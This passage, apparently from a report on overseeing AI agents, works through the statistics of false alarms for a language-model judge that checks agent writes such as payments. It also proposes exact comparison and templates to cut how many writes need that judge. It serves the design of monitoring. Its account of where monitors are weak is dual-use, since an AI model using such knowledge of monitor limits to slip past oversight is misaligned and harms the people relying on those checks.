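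For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. Few studies are large enough to demonstrate such a rate. Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged none of 100 correct runs, but by his calculation its true rate could still be as high as 3.6%, which would mean 360 false alarms here. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, someone would need about 30,000 correct writes without a false alarm.

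Exact comparison with a trusted copy can reach this level. A harness can therefore check recipients, amounts and account numbers exactly, use templates for routine messages, and send only the remaining free-form text to a language model. If 500 of the 10,000 writes go to the model, a 1% false alarm rate produces five false alarms instead of 100.
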